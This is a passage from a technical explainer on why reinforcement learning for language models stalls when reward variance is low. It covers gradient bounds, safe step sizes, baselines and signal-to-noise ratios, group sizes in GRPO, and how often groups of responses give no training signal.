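When $\mu$ is far below zero, the reinforcement-learning speed is proportional to $e^\mu$ and therefore tiny, while the supervised speed is nearly constant. Solving both equations shows that reinforcement learning takes time of at least order $1/\sigma_0^2$, where $\sigma_0$ is the initial reward standard deviation for that input. Supervised finetuning takes time of at most order $\ln(1/\sigma_0)$.

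With two labels and one input, the exact times are the one-logit times divided by 4 for reinforcement learning and by 2 for supervised finetuning. Both methods are twice as fast because two separate logits move apart, and the wider reward scale doubles the speed of reinforcement learning again.

Razin and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks, on two image datasets and one sentence-similarity dataset. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels per input. For some inputs, none of those labels was rewarded during later finetuning. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on these inputs in a reasonable time, even with Adam, whereas supervised finetuning quickly reached the maximum on all inputs. Unlucky sampling does not explain the failure, because the tasks have so few labels that the researchers could compute the exact gradient.

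### A lower bound for any language model

Razin and colleagues (2025) bounded how fast the reward can rise under gradient flow, even though nobody can solve its equations for a large language model. Their proof tracks $v$, the reward variance averaged over the training prompts, during training. As before, $L$ is the number of tokens in a response. $\Gamma$ is the largest value that $\gamma$, the norm of the logits' Jacobian, takes for any prompt during the period in question.

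The steps are easiest to see without a KL penalty:

1. For one prompt, the gradient of the reward variance is the average of $(r(x,y) - V(x))^2\, g(y)$ over the policy's responses. The log-probability gradient $g(y)$ has length at most $2L\Gamma$, so the gradient of the variance has length at most $2L\Gamma$ times the variance. The variance can therefore grow only in proportion to its current size.
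2. The parameters move at a speed equal to the length of the gradient of $\phi$, and the vanishing-gradient theorem limits this speed to a multiple of $v^{1/3}$.
3. Multiplying the two limits gives $dv/dt \le 24L^2\Gamma^2 v^{4/3}$. (The constant leaves room for a KL penalty.)
4. Solving this inequality from an initial variance $v_0$ gives
$$v(t) \le \frac{v_0}{\left(1 - 8L^2\Gamma^2 v_0^{1/3}\, t\right)^3}.$$

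The variance thus stays close to its initial value until $t$ becomes comparable to $v_0^{-1/3}/(8L^2\Gamma^2)$. Until then the parameters barely move, so no expected reward can change much. Razin and colleagues describe this as the higher derivatives of the objective vanishing along with the gradient.

Their theorem concerns the time $t_\Delta$ until the expected reward for some prompt has risen by $\Delta$:

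$$t_\Delta \ge \frac{\min\left\{1 - e^{-\Delta/9},\; 1 - e^{-7/(3\lambda)}\right\}}{8L^2\Gamma^2} \cdot v_0^{-1/3},$$

where $\lambda$ is the coefficient of the KL penalty. The variance $v_0$ comes from the reward used in training, but the bound covers the rise of any reward with values between −1 and 1. In particular, the ground truth reward cannot rise quickly either. The prompt need not be in the training set.

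### What the bound leaves out

The KL penalty hardly matters. Its term is the smaller of the two only if $\lambda$ exceeds $21/\Delta$. No reward can rise by more than 2, so this threshold is at least 10.5, far above the values normally used.

Response length matters much more. For 1,000 tokens, $L^2$ is a million, so the guaranteed time is very short unless the variance is extremely low. $\Gamma$ could also grow during training and weaken the bound further. Razin and colleagues acknowledge this, but they doubt that low-variance training is fast in practice, because reward variance strongly correlated with the rise in reward in their experiments.

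The bound is loose even in the one-logit example, where $L$ and $\Gamma$ are both 1. Starting from a pass rate of 1%, the lower bound on training time is 0.03 units, while the true time is 108. Starting from 0.01%, the bound is 0.15 and the true time is 10,017.

Some of this slack comes from the exponent in the vanishing-gradient theorem. Repeating the proof with the linear Cauchy–Schwarz bound, and without a KL penalty, gives

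$$t_\Delta \ge \frac{1 - e^{-\Delta/2}}{2L^2\Gamma^2} \cdot v_0^{-1/2}.$$

This raises the two guarantees to 1.1 and 11. No general proof can improve on the exponent of −1/2, because multiplying every training reward by 0.01 makes the standard deviation 100 times smaller and slows gradient flow by exactly a factor of 100. But if the variance is low because success is rare, as in the one-logit example, the time grows like $1/v_0$, much faster than $v_0^{-1/2}$.

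The theorem also assumes exact gradients, and it depends on the average variance over all training prompts. If half of the prompts have a variance of 0.25, the average is at least 0.125, and the bound allows rapid progress on every prompt, including those where the policy almost always fails. The bound may be too optimistic for these hard prompts, although training on one prompt can improve the answers to another.

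In a simulation, Suk and Duan trained a small softmax policy to pick the best of 100 options for each input, using only inputs with pass rates between 20% and 80%. Across 500 evaluation inputs, the policy improved exponentially fast on some and not at all on others.

### How large a step is safe?

Gradient flow takes infinitely small steps, so it cannot show whether larger steps would shorten the wait. Suk and Duan study finite steps for 0/1 rewards. They write each update as a step of length $\eta$ in a direction $w$ of unit length, and define the *gap alignment* $\Delta\mu = w \cdot (g^+ - g^-)$, which measures how far the step points along the gradient gap. For small enough $\eta$, they prove that one step changes the log-odds of success by $\eta\,\Delta\mu$, with an error of at most

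$$(S + 8G^2)\,\eta^2.$$

$G$ is an upper limit on the length of a response's log-probability gradient, and $S$ is an upper limit on how fast that gradient changes as the parameters change.

The gain is proportional to the step length and the possible error to its square, so there is a safe range. If

$$\eta \le \frac{\Delta\mu}{2(S+8G^2)} \quad \text{and} \quad \eta \le \frac{1}{2\sqrt{S}},$$

every step raises the log-odds by at least $\eta\,\Delta\mu/2$. If the alignment also stays above some positive constant, a fixed step length makes the failure rate shrink exponentially.

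Training can fail when the step length exceeds the limit. Suk and Duan construct a problem in which every update points in a good direction, but any constant step length between $60\,\Delta\mu/(S+G^2)$ and $1/(2\sqrt{S+G^2})$ lowers the pass rate at every step until it approaches zero. The factor of 60 is not sharp.

In the one-logit example, $G = 1$, $S = 1/4$ and the gradient gap is 1, so steps of up to 0.061 are safe at every pass rate. Ordinary gradient ascent takes steps of length $\alpha\,p(1-p)$, which are longest at a pass rate of 50%, where the largest safe learning rate is 0.24. At a pass rate of 0.01%, the same learning rate produces steps 2,500 times shorter than the limit. Getting from 0.01% to 50% then takes about 41,000 steps, compared with 152 if every step went in the same direction but had the longest safe length.

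Raising the learning rate is still not an easy fix, because all the prompts in a batch share one update. Suk and Duan leave it to future work to adapt updates to each prompt.

They also derive a limit that takes account of individual tokens. In simplified form, the safe step length is proportional to

$$\frac{\Delta\mu\,(1-p)}{T},$$

where $T$ is the typical response length. Twice as many tokens therefore halve the safe step. A matching counterexample shows that, in the worst case, this dependence on length is unavoidable.

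The factor $1-p$ matters late in training. Ordinary gradient ascent already includes this factor, since its steps shrink with $p(1-p)$. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so its steps shrink only with $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and can become too long as the pass rate $p$ nears 100%. Suk and Duan suggest that these overlong steps may be why training sometimes stalls below a perfect score.

One test of the theory used a language model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, trained with GRPO on three mathematics datasets. Accuracy rose with the running total of $\eta\,\Delta\mu$ in roughly the predicted way. The test is weak because the running total can only increase, and accuracy usually increases during training too.

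### Why the theoretical remedies are little used

Two known methods remove the flat region in theory, but Razin and colleagues consider both impractical for language models.

*Natural policy gradient* multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which is the average of $g(y)\,g(y)^\top$ over the policy's responses. In the one-logit example, this matrix is the single number $p(1-p)$, so its inverse exactly cancels the reward variance in the gradient. The log-odds then rise at a constant speed of 1, and $p$ takes 9.2 units of time to rise from 0.01% to 50%, instead of 10,017.

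For a model with $P$ parameters, however, the matrix has $P \times P$ entries. With 8 billion parameters, that is $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ numbers, too many to store, let alone invert. Some approximations of the matrix need less memory and compute, but they can only rescale the gradient computed from sampled responses. With a 0/1 reward, that gradient is zero until the policy samples a correct response.

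*Entropy regularisation* adds a bonus for spreading probability over many responses. With a bonus coefficient $\beta$, the log-odds in the one-logit example rise at speed $p(1-p)(1-\beta z)$. Even with $\beta = 1$, raising the pass rate from 0.01% to 50% takes about 1,100 units, and the policy settles at 73% because the bonus also discourages certainty.

The entropy bonus helps language models even less. Spreading probability evenly over two possible responses produces the correct one half the time, but spreading it evenly over all possible token sequences produces almost only gibberish, so the bonus is unlikely to push the policy towards better answers. In the 2023 experiments on NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about stories, PPO reached a training reward of 0.101 without the bonus. With bonus coefficients of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, the reward was 0.080, 0.024 and 0.011.

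## If reward variance carries the signal, why do methods try to reduce variance?

The proofs so far assume exact gradients, but real training estimates them from a few sampled responses. Baselines reduce the variance of these gradient estimates without changing the gaps between rewards. A good baseline therefore makes the gradient easier to estimate accurately, but doesn't make it larger.

The one-logit policy is an exact example of this. Its log-probability gradient is $1-p$ for a correct response and $-p$ for an incorrect one. At a pass rate of $p = 1\%$, the true gradient is $p(1-p) = 0.0099$. The table shows how much one sampled response contributes to the gradient estimate under three baselines.

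| Baseline | Correct response | Incorrect response | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0985 |
| 0.01 (the pass rate) | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0975 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0 |

With a baseline of 0.99, every response gives the exact gradient, so the estimate has no noise. The reward variance is still 0.0099, though, and under gradient flow the policy still takes 108 units of time to reach a pass rate of 50%. This perfect baseline exists only because making the one wrong response less likely must make the right one more likely, and language models have no equivalent.

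### How signal and noise depend on the pass rate

Take $G$ responses to one prompt, 0/1 rewards and, for now, the exact pass rate as the baseline. The estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} (r_i - p)\, g(y_i).$$

Its average is the true gradient, $p(1-p)(g^+ - g^-)$. If $d$ is the length of the gradient gap, the squared signal is $p^2(1-p)^2 d^2$.

The noise is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true gradient. Because the responses are independent, it equals the variance of a single response's contribution divided by $G$:

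$$\text{noise} = \frac{1}{G}\left( \mathbb{E}\left[(r-p)^2\, \|g(y)\|^2\right] - p^2(1-p)^2 d^2 \right).$$

Now assume that the squared length of the log-probability gradient has the same average, $m$, for correct and incorrect responses. The expectation then equals $p(1-p)\,m$, and the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\text{squared signal}}{\text{noise}} = \frac{G\,p(1-p)\,d^2}{m - p(1-p)\,d^2} \approx G\,p(1-p)\,\frac{d^2}{m}.$$

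The approximation holds when the noise of a single response is much larger than the signal. The squared signal has two factors of the reward variance, $p(1-p)$, and the noise has one, so their ratio has one.

Lower reward variance thus makes the estimate less noisy, but the signal shrinks faster than the noise. The next table gives both as lengths, relative to their values at a pass rate of 50%, for prompts with equal $d$ and $m$.

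| Pass rate | Signal | Noise (standard deviation) | Responses needed to match 8 at a 50% pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.60 | 22 |
| 1% | 0.040 | 0.20 | 202 |
| 0.1% | 0.0040 | 0.063 | 2,002 |

Definitions of the ratio vary. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) uses the square root and computes it separately for each parameter. It cites experiments by Roberts and Tedrake in which the ratio tracked how well policies learned from a fixed number of evaluations.

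*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a study of language-model agents that act over several turns, sorted prompts into six equal groups by reward variance. The length of the reward-driven gradient rose with each step up in variance, while that of the gradient from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus stayed flat. Those two terms therefore dominated the update on the lowest-variance prompts. Because a sampled gradient contains both signal and noise, its length does not show how much of the increase was signal.

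### When correct and incorrect responses have gradients of different sizes

Let $m^+$ and $m^-$ be the average squared lengths for correct and incorrect responses. The ratio becomes

$$\text{SNR} \approx \frac{G\,p(1-p)\,d^2}{(1-p)\,m^+ + p\,m^-}.$$

On a hard prompt, where $p$ is small, the noise comes mainly from the rare correct responses, because they have by far the largest advantages. On an easy prompt, it comes mainly from the rare incorrect ones.

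The best pass rate also moves. With $d$, $m^+$ and $m^-$ fixed, the ratio peaks at

$$p = \frac{\sqrt{m^+}}{\sqrt{m^+} + \sqrt{m^-}}.$$

The peak is at a pass rate of one third if the gradients of correct responses are typically half as long as those of incorrect ones, and at two thirds if they are twice as long.

No combination of sizes can keep the ratio high at the extremes. The average squared length of a set of vectors is at least the squared length of their average, so $m^+ \ge (1-p)^2 d^2$ and $m^- \ge p^2 d^2$. Substituting these into the exact noise formula cancels $d$ and gives

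$$\text{SNR} \le \frac{G\,p(1-p)}{(1-2p)^2}.$$

For eight responses at a pass rate of 1%, this is 0.08. For pass rates below 25% or above 75%, the bound implies that the ratio is less than $4G\,p(1-p)$. *SPEED-RL* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) states this result as a theorem for leave-one-out baselines. The preprint carries a September 2025 notice that an issue is under investigation. The derivation here does not rely on the preprint's proof, and it also covers leave-one-out baselines, because estimating the pass rate only adds noise.

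### What a baseline can and cannot remove

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a baseline is a *control variate*, a standard way to make an estimate less noisy by subtracting a quantity whose average is known. Here the quantity is $b\,g(y)$, which averages to zero and so adds no bias.

If gradient size does not depend on correctness, the noise with baseline $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{G}\left( \left[\,p(1-p) + (p-b)^2\,\right] m - p^2(1-p)^2 d^2 \right).$$

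Only the term $(p-b)^2$ depends on the baseline. It vanishes at $b = p$, and the remaining noise comes from the reward variance itself.

The benefit of a baseline depends on how far the rewards are from zero. With 0/1 rewards, using the baseline $b = p$ instead of none reduces the bracket from $p$ to $p(1-p)$, which is a tenfold cut at a pass rate of 90% but only a 1% cut at a pass rate of 1%. With rewards of −1 and 1, subtracting the mean reward at a pass rate of 1% cuts the bracket about 25-fold, because without a baseline every failure contributes as much to it as a success does.

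If gradient size does depend on the reward, the mean reward is no longer the best baseline. Setting the derivative of the noise with respect to $b$ to zero gives

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\,r\,\|g(y)\|^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|g(y)\|^2\right]},$$

an average reward in which responses with long gradients count for more. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) derives this formula and notes that it equals the mean reward only if the reward is uncorrelated with the squared gradient. In the one-logit example it gives $b^* = 1-p$, the 0.99 in the first table. Weaver and Tao (2013), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had found the plain average reward to be optimal in a limiting case of a different setting, where an agent acts indefinitely.

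In practice $p$ is unknown, so RLOO estimates it for each response by the mean reward of the other responses. The plain group mean also includes the response's own reward, which shrinks the advantage by the factor $(G-1)/G$.

### GRPO's gradient as an average over pairs

The leave-one-out estimate has another form that makes the role of reward differences explicit. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that it equals the average, over all pairs of responses in the group, of

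$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_i - r_j)\,\left(g(y_i) - g(y_j)\right).$$

An average of this kind over all pairs in a sample is called a *U-statistic*. The result covers a simplified GRPO that omits the KL penalty, division by the standard deviation, and importance sampling, which reweights responses so that one batch can be used for several updates. Zhou and colleagues extend the theory to include all three.

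The formula has no baseline, and pairs of responses with equal rewards contribute nothing. If $k$ of $G$ responses are correct, $k(G-k)$ pairs contribute. With two correct responses out of eight, that is 12 pairs out of 28. On average the contributing share is $2p(1-p)$, twice the reward variance. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) finds that the mean square of the advantages within a group is also proportional to $k(G-k)$, which is largest when half the responses are correct.

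The noise of a U-statistic can be split into uncorrelated parts. One is the noise of an estimator that uses the exact expected reward as its baseline. The other comes from estimating the baseline, and it shrinks much faster as the group grows. If gradient size does not depend on correctness and the signal is small, the second part is about $1/(G-1)$ as large as the first for a group of size $G$: 100% for a group of two, 14% for eight and 1.6% for 64.

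Zhou and colleagues tested this on 500 arithmetic questions with three versions of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. At $G = 8$ the leave-one-out estimate was already close to the estimate with the exact baseline, and at $G = 32$ or $64$ the two were nearly indistinguishable. The estimate without a baseline was the noisiest in every case.

### How large should a group be?

Larger groups give better baselines, but with a fixed number of responses per step they leave room for fewer prompts. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, a follow-up to the work of Zhou and colleagues, give the exact trade-off. For $N$ responses per step, the mean squared error of the batch gradient is

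$$\frac{1}{N}\left( c_1 G + c_2 + \frac{c_3}{G-1} \right).$$

- $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient differs between prompts.
- $c_2$ is the noise of a single response with the exact baseline.
- $c_3$ governs the extra noise from estimating the baseline. It is the average over prompts of $m$ times the reward variance, plus the average squared gradient.

The error is smallest at $G^* = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$ for any budget $N$. Gong and colleagues estimated the ratios for five datasets at step 150 of training. The last two columns of the table follow from these estimates.

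| Dataset | $c_3/c_1$ | Best group size | Error at $G=8$, relative to best | Error at $G=64$, relative to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base conversion | 7.0 | 3.6 | 1.20 | 5.20 |
| Decimal arithmetic | 28.2 | 6.3 | 1.01 | 2.34 |
| Prime factorisation | 40.9 | 7.4 | 1.00 | 1.87 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 290.9 | 18.1 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| DAPO-Math-17k (harder mathematics) | 507.3 | 23.5 | 1.06 | 1.04 |

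For the two mathematics datasets, any group size from 8 to 64 comes within about 10% of the best. This may explain why Zhou and colleagues saw little difference between group sizes in their training runs. On GSM8K, with 1,024 responses per step and five runs per setting, a group size of 32 had the highest accuracy at nearly every checkpoint, but most differences were not statistically significant. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model once for each combination of six group sizes and three budgets. All 18 accuracies fell between 74.9% and 78.2%.

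The synthetic tasks are more sensitive to group size, and the best size changes during training. Gong and colleagues therefore re-estimate it from extra samples, mostly every 50 steps, and report better policies than with fixed group sizes, with a modest increase in training time. $c_1$ is hard to estimate because it is so small, and an estimate near zero would lead to an enormous group. Their method guards against this by penalising group sizes whose error is uncertain.

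The formula also implies that the best group size is larger for harder prompts. When every prompt has a low pass rate $p$, $c_3$ is roughly proportional to $p$ and $c_1$ to $p^2$, so the best group size grows like $1/\sqrt{p}$ as $p$ falls.

The same measurements partly test the assumption about gradient sizes. If squared gradient length is unrelated to the squared advantage and the signal is small, $c_3/c_2$ should be close to 1, and it ranged from 0.91 to 1.01. But opposite deviations on hard and easy prompts could cancel in this average, and the estimates cover only the last four of the models' 28 blocks of layers.

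### A separate baseline for every token

Long responses are noisier because every token adds a random contribution to $g(y)$. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) links this noise to training collapse, in which the gradient suddenly surges and the model's scores fall. The paper also points out that responses in the same group can differ greatly in how noisy they are, which a plain average doesn't account for.

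Their remedy adapts the weighted baseline $b^*$. For each response $i$, they add up the squared gradient lengths of its tokens up to position $t$ and call the sum $W_t^{(i)}$. When the reward arrives only at the end, the baseline for position $t$ is

$$B_t = \frac{\sum_i r_i\, W_t^{(i)}}{\sum_i W_t^{(i)}}.$$

Suppose two correct responses have $W_t = 10$ each and two incorrect ones have $W_t = 30$ each. The group mean is 0.5, but $B_t$ is $20/80 = 0.25$. The advantages change from ±0.5 to 0.75 for the correct responses and −0.25 for the incorrect ones, so the noisier responses get smaller weights. The gap between the correct and incorrect advantages is still 1.

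Computing the true gradient length of every token would need a separate backward pass for each. Li and colleagues instead use the gradient with respect to the logits, whose squared length is

$$1 - 2\pi(y_t) + \sum_v \pi(v)^2,$$

where $\pi(y_t)$ is the probability of the sampled token and the sum runs over the vocabulary. A choice between two equally likely tokens gives 0.5. A token with a probability of 99%, with the remaining 1% on one alternative, gives only 0.0002.

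They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer mathematics questions directly and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer them using Python code. The table gives each method's peak score in percent on two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The global baseline is $b^*$ with the same approximation of gradient length. SimpleTIR is an existing method that filters out invalid tool-using responses.

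| Method | Direct, AIME 2025 | Direct, AIME 2024 | With code, AIME 2025 | With code, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.31 | 31.35 | 18.54 | 27.60 |
| RLOO | 24.38 | 28.96 | 20.10 | 25.00 |
| Global baseline | 30.10 | 33.13 | 21.15 | 30.63 |
| SimpleTIR | – | – | 26.67 | 37.91 |
| Token baseline | 30.31 | 37.29 | 28.13 | 41.46 |

On AIME 2025 without code, the global baseline achieved nearly all of the gain. Varying the baseline by token added much more in the runs with code. The token baseline also performed about as well with groups of 4 as with groups of 32, and using the smaller groups cut the number of generated tokens by 66% without code and 68% with it.

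The method is biased because each response contributes to its own baseline. Li and colleagues consider this bias negligible, but in a group of four, a response supplies a quarter of its own baseline on average. Because the weights are unequal, changing the learning rate cannot fully correct for the bias.

### Learning rates that follow the signal-to-noise ratio

Noise also limits how large a step is worth taking. Let $\kappa$ be an upper limit on how fast the true gradient changes as the parameters move. A step with learning rate $\eta$ then raises the expected reward, on average, by at least

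$$\eta\,\|\nabla V\|^2 - \frac{\kappa\,\eta^2}{2}\left( \|\nabla V\|^2 + \text{noise} \right).$$

At $\eta = 1/\kappa$, a sensible choice for exact gradients, this guarantee is positive only if the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds 1, as Zhang and colleagues also show. The learning rate that maximises the guarantee is

$$\eta = \frac{1}{\kappa} \cdot \frac{\text{SNR}}{1 + \text{SNR}}.$$

In *OBLR-PO*, Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025) derive a rule of this form and combine it with the gradient-weighted baseline $b^*$, which they estimate from the other responses in the group. They trained two Qwen3 base models for 60 steps, with 128 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. They compared the result with GRPO, PPO, RLOO and ReMax (which uses the reward of the model's most predictable response as its baseline).

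With OBLR-PO, the 4-billion-parameter model matched or beat every competing method on five mathematics benchmarks, mostly by small margins. It scored 88.6% on GSM8K, against 88.3% for GRPO, and tied with RLOO at 67.8% on MATH500. The largest gain was on AMC23, where it scored 55.0% against 50.0% for ReMax, but each problem on that test is worth 2.5 points, so the difference is two problems. The 8-billion-parameter model was best or tied for best on four benchmarks and trailed RLOO on AMC23, 47.5% to 55.0%. Since OBLR-PO changes both the baseline and the learning rate, these scores do not show which change helped.

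The formula used by Huang and colleagues also slightly underestimates the noise, because it divides all of the noise by the total number of responses. The decomposition by Gong and colleagues shows that the part due to differences between prompts shrinks only as the number of prompts grows.

A learning rate proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio protects training from noise, but it also makes training slower to leave a flat region. If success is rare on every prompt in the batch, the gradient and the signal-to-noise ratio both shrink in proportion to the reward variance. The average step is proportional to the product of the two, so a tenfold drop in reward variance makes the step about a hundred times smaller.

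## How common are prompts that give no signal?

With 0/1 rewards, whether a group has zero variance depends on the pass rate and on luck. All $G$ responses are correct with probability $p^G$ and all are incorrect with probability $(1-p)^G$, so

$$P(\text{zero variance}) = p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

| Pass rate | $G=4$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 0.8% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
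| 30% | 25% | 5.8% | 0.3% | <0.01% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 94% |

The formula is symmetric, so a pass rate of 90% gives the same figures as 10%. Larger groups help a lot at moderate pass rates but very little at extreme ones. At a pass rate of 1%, going from 8 to 16 responses doubles the sampling compute but lowers the probability that a prompt gives no signal only from 92% to 85%.

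*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) defines a threshold pass rate below which most groups have zero reward variance. It is the pass rate $p$ at which $(1-p)^G$, the probability that all $G$ responses in a group fail, equals one half. Solving for $p$ gives $1 - 2^{-1/G}$, or roughly $0.69/G$. The threshold is 8.3% for groups of 8, 4.2% for groups of 16 and 1.1% for groups of 64.

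### Unlucky groups and hopeless prompts

A zero-variance group can come from a prompt whose reward variance really is close to zero, or from a prompt with useful variance that happened not to show up in the sample. Drawing more samples helps only in the second case.

Unlucky groups waste responses, but with RLOO they do not distort the gradient on average. A group with $k$ correct responses contributes

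$$\frac{k(G-k)}{G(G-1)}$$

times the difference between the average log-probability gradients of its correct and incorrect responses. For one correct response out of eight, the factor is 1/8. At a pass rate of 1% the reward variance is 0.0099, so this contribution is about 13 times larger than the exact gradient calls for. It makes up for the 92% of groups that contribute nothing. Training on such a prompt therefore consists of long stretches without any update and an occasional large, noisy one.

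A single group reveals little about which kind of prompt produced it. At 95% confidence, eight failures in a row rule out only pass rates above 31%. Ruling out pass rates above 1% takes about 300 consecutive failures.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) shows that training can have very different effects on problems that a model fails in every sampled attempt. The researchers picked ten mathematics problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model had failed eight times out of eight, then ran GRPO on each problem separately, filling every batch with copies of it. The average reward rose to at least 0.98 on seven problems and stayed at zero on the other three.

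One of the seven started with an average reward of 0.43, so its eight earlier failures were probably bad luck. At that pass rate, about one group in 90 fails all eight attempts. The other six started between 0 and 0.02. Because the batch is filled with copies of one problem, a single step at the default setting of 128 prompts with eight responses each draws 1,024 responses to that problem, enough to find a success that occurs once in several hundred attempts. A normal run would draw only eight responses to the problem before moving on.

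Chance explains only some of the uninformative prompts in a dataset. *Act Only When It Pays* found that prompts that are uninformative in one epoch (one pass through the training data) are likely to remain so in the next few. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, measured this persistence for models learning to call software tools. During most of training, if all responses to a prompt were correct in one epoch, the chance that all would be correct in the next exceeded 0.8 for single-turn tasks and 0.9 for multi-turn tasks.

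With groups of eight, a prompt needs a pass rate of about 97% to have an 80% chance that all its responses pass again. At a pass rate of 90%, the chance would be only 43%. Most of these prompts were therefore already close to fully solved, although some of the repeats occurred because the policy improved between epochs. The figures cover only solved prompts. Prompts that fail every time may behave differently, since training on other prompts can make them solvable.

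### Low-variance prompts in the GRUE benchmark

The problem predates the current use of verifiable rewards. In 2023, Razin and colleagues looked for it in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5-base, two small models by today's standards. Before any finetuning, they sampled ten responses per training input and scored them with a task-specific metric or a learned reward model.

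Three of the seven datasets contained many inputs with a low average reward and a reward standard deviation near zero: NarrativeQA, ToTTo (describing a table in one sentence) and, to a lesser degree, CommonGen (writing a sentence from given words). NarrativeQA and ToTTo inputs look unlike the text the models had learned from, and the models often continued the input instead of doing the task, so all their likely responses scored about equally badly. IMDB, where the model continues film reviews, had few such inputs, and most had either a sizeable spread of rewards or an already high average.

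Razin and colleagues then trained the models with PPO and, separately, with supervised finetuning. The table gives the correlations, across inputs, between the initial reward standard deviation and the absolute change in average reward.

| Dataset | PPO | Supervised finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| ToTTo | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| IMDB | 0.72 | 0.72 |

On NarrativeQA and ToTTo, PPO changed the reward on low-variance inputs much less than on other inputs, while supervised finetuning changed the two by more similar amounts. The comparison with supervised finetuning is necessary because the correlation can be high even when vanishing gradients do no harm. This is the case in the IMDB row, where low-variance inputs mostly had a high reward from the start, so neither method could change it much.

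The same pattern held across datasets. For each dataset, Razin and colleagues took the 10th percentile of the inputs' initial reward standard deviations, excluding inputs with an average reward above 0.9. The lower this percentile, the further PPO's final reward fell behind that of supervised finetuning.

These are correlations, and poor exploration could also produce them. If good responses are rare, PPO may never sample one, and its gradient estimates will be bad even if the exact gradient is large. Supervised finetuning doesn't have this problem because it trains on the right answers.

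Razin and colleagues' controlled experiments with image and sentence-similarity tasks rule out this explanation because they used exact gradients, which require no sampling. Reinforcement learning still stalled on the low-variance inputs, but it had no difficulty with inputs whose rewarded label the network already chose fairly often. Both kinds of input shared a network and an optimiser, so the difference must come from how the network initially distributed probability across the labels.

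The experiments show that a vanishing gradient is enough to stall training, but not how much of PPO's trouble on NarrativeQA came from the small gradient and how much from poor sampling. In language models the two usually occur together, because when successes are rare, the exact gradient is small and most groups contain no success.

### How many groups have zero variance in current training?

A dataset's pass rates determine the share of zero-variance groups at the start of training. Bay and Yearick estimated this share for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems, each with 64 recorded attempts by Llama-3.1-8B. Of the groups drawn from these attempts, 59% had zero variance at a group size of 4, 43% at 8 and 30% at 16. All 64 attempts failed on 4.0% of the problems and all succeeded on 7.2%.

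A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail 64 attempts in a row more often than not, so some of the problems in the combined 11.2% would yield mixed groups with more attempts. Bay and Yearick therefore go too far in treating that figure as a floor that no group size can lower. Their formula-based estimate of 17% for groups of 64 is also too high, because it takes each measured solve rate as exact, and sampling error in those rates inflates the result. The direct count at that size is the 11.2%.

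Logs from real training runs show larger shares. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed a standard GRPO run on MATH with eight responses per prompt. Of 16,882 logged steps, 9,922 (58.8%) produced zero-variance groups, which accounted for more than 46 million generated tokens.

In the tool-calling runs of Liu and colleagues, only about 20% of prompts had any spread in reward, even though the researchers had already removed prompts that were too easy or too hard for the model. That filtering and other cleaning had cut the single-turn data from 63,000 examples to 2,300 and the multi-turn data from 23,000 to 2,600. Filtering once before training evidently does not keep prompts informative for long.

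The share of prompts that give no signal can be even higher for part of a run. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, which studies code generation, reports 85% at the worst point of training. If every problem had the same pass rate and each group had eight responses, that would correspond to a pass rate of about 2%.

At the other end of the range, *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) reports that about 5% of groups still had zero variance after several countermeasures. The paper describes a model with hundreds of billions of parameters from the e-commerce company Shopee. The developers removed prompts that smaller models nearly always solved, and they sampled more responses per prompt, which reduced the zero-variance rate by 17%. They also added penalties for length and repetition to the reward. These penalties can give different rewards to wrong answers of different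 lengths, so the 5% understates how often all responses were equally right or wrong.

These percentages can't be used to compare the methods, because they depend on the group size, the reward and how difficult the data is for the particular model. They do show that in ordinary runs with 0/1 rewards and small groups, half or more of the responses can go to groups that give no training signal.

### How the share changes during training

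As a prompt's pass rate rises from 1% to 50%, the chance that all eight responses in a group get the same reward, leaving zero variance, falls from 92% to 0.8%. It climbs back to 92% as the pass rate reaches 99%. *Each Prompt Matters* notes that all responses to a prompt may be poor early in training and all may be good late in training.

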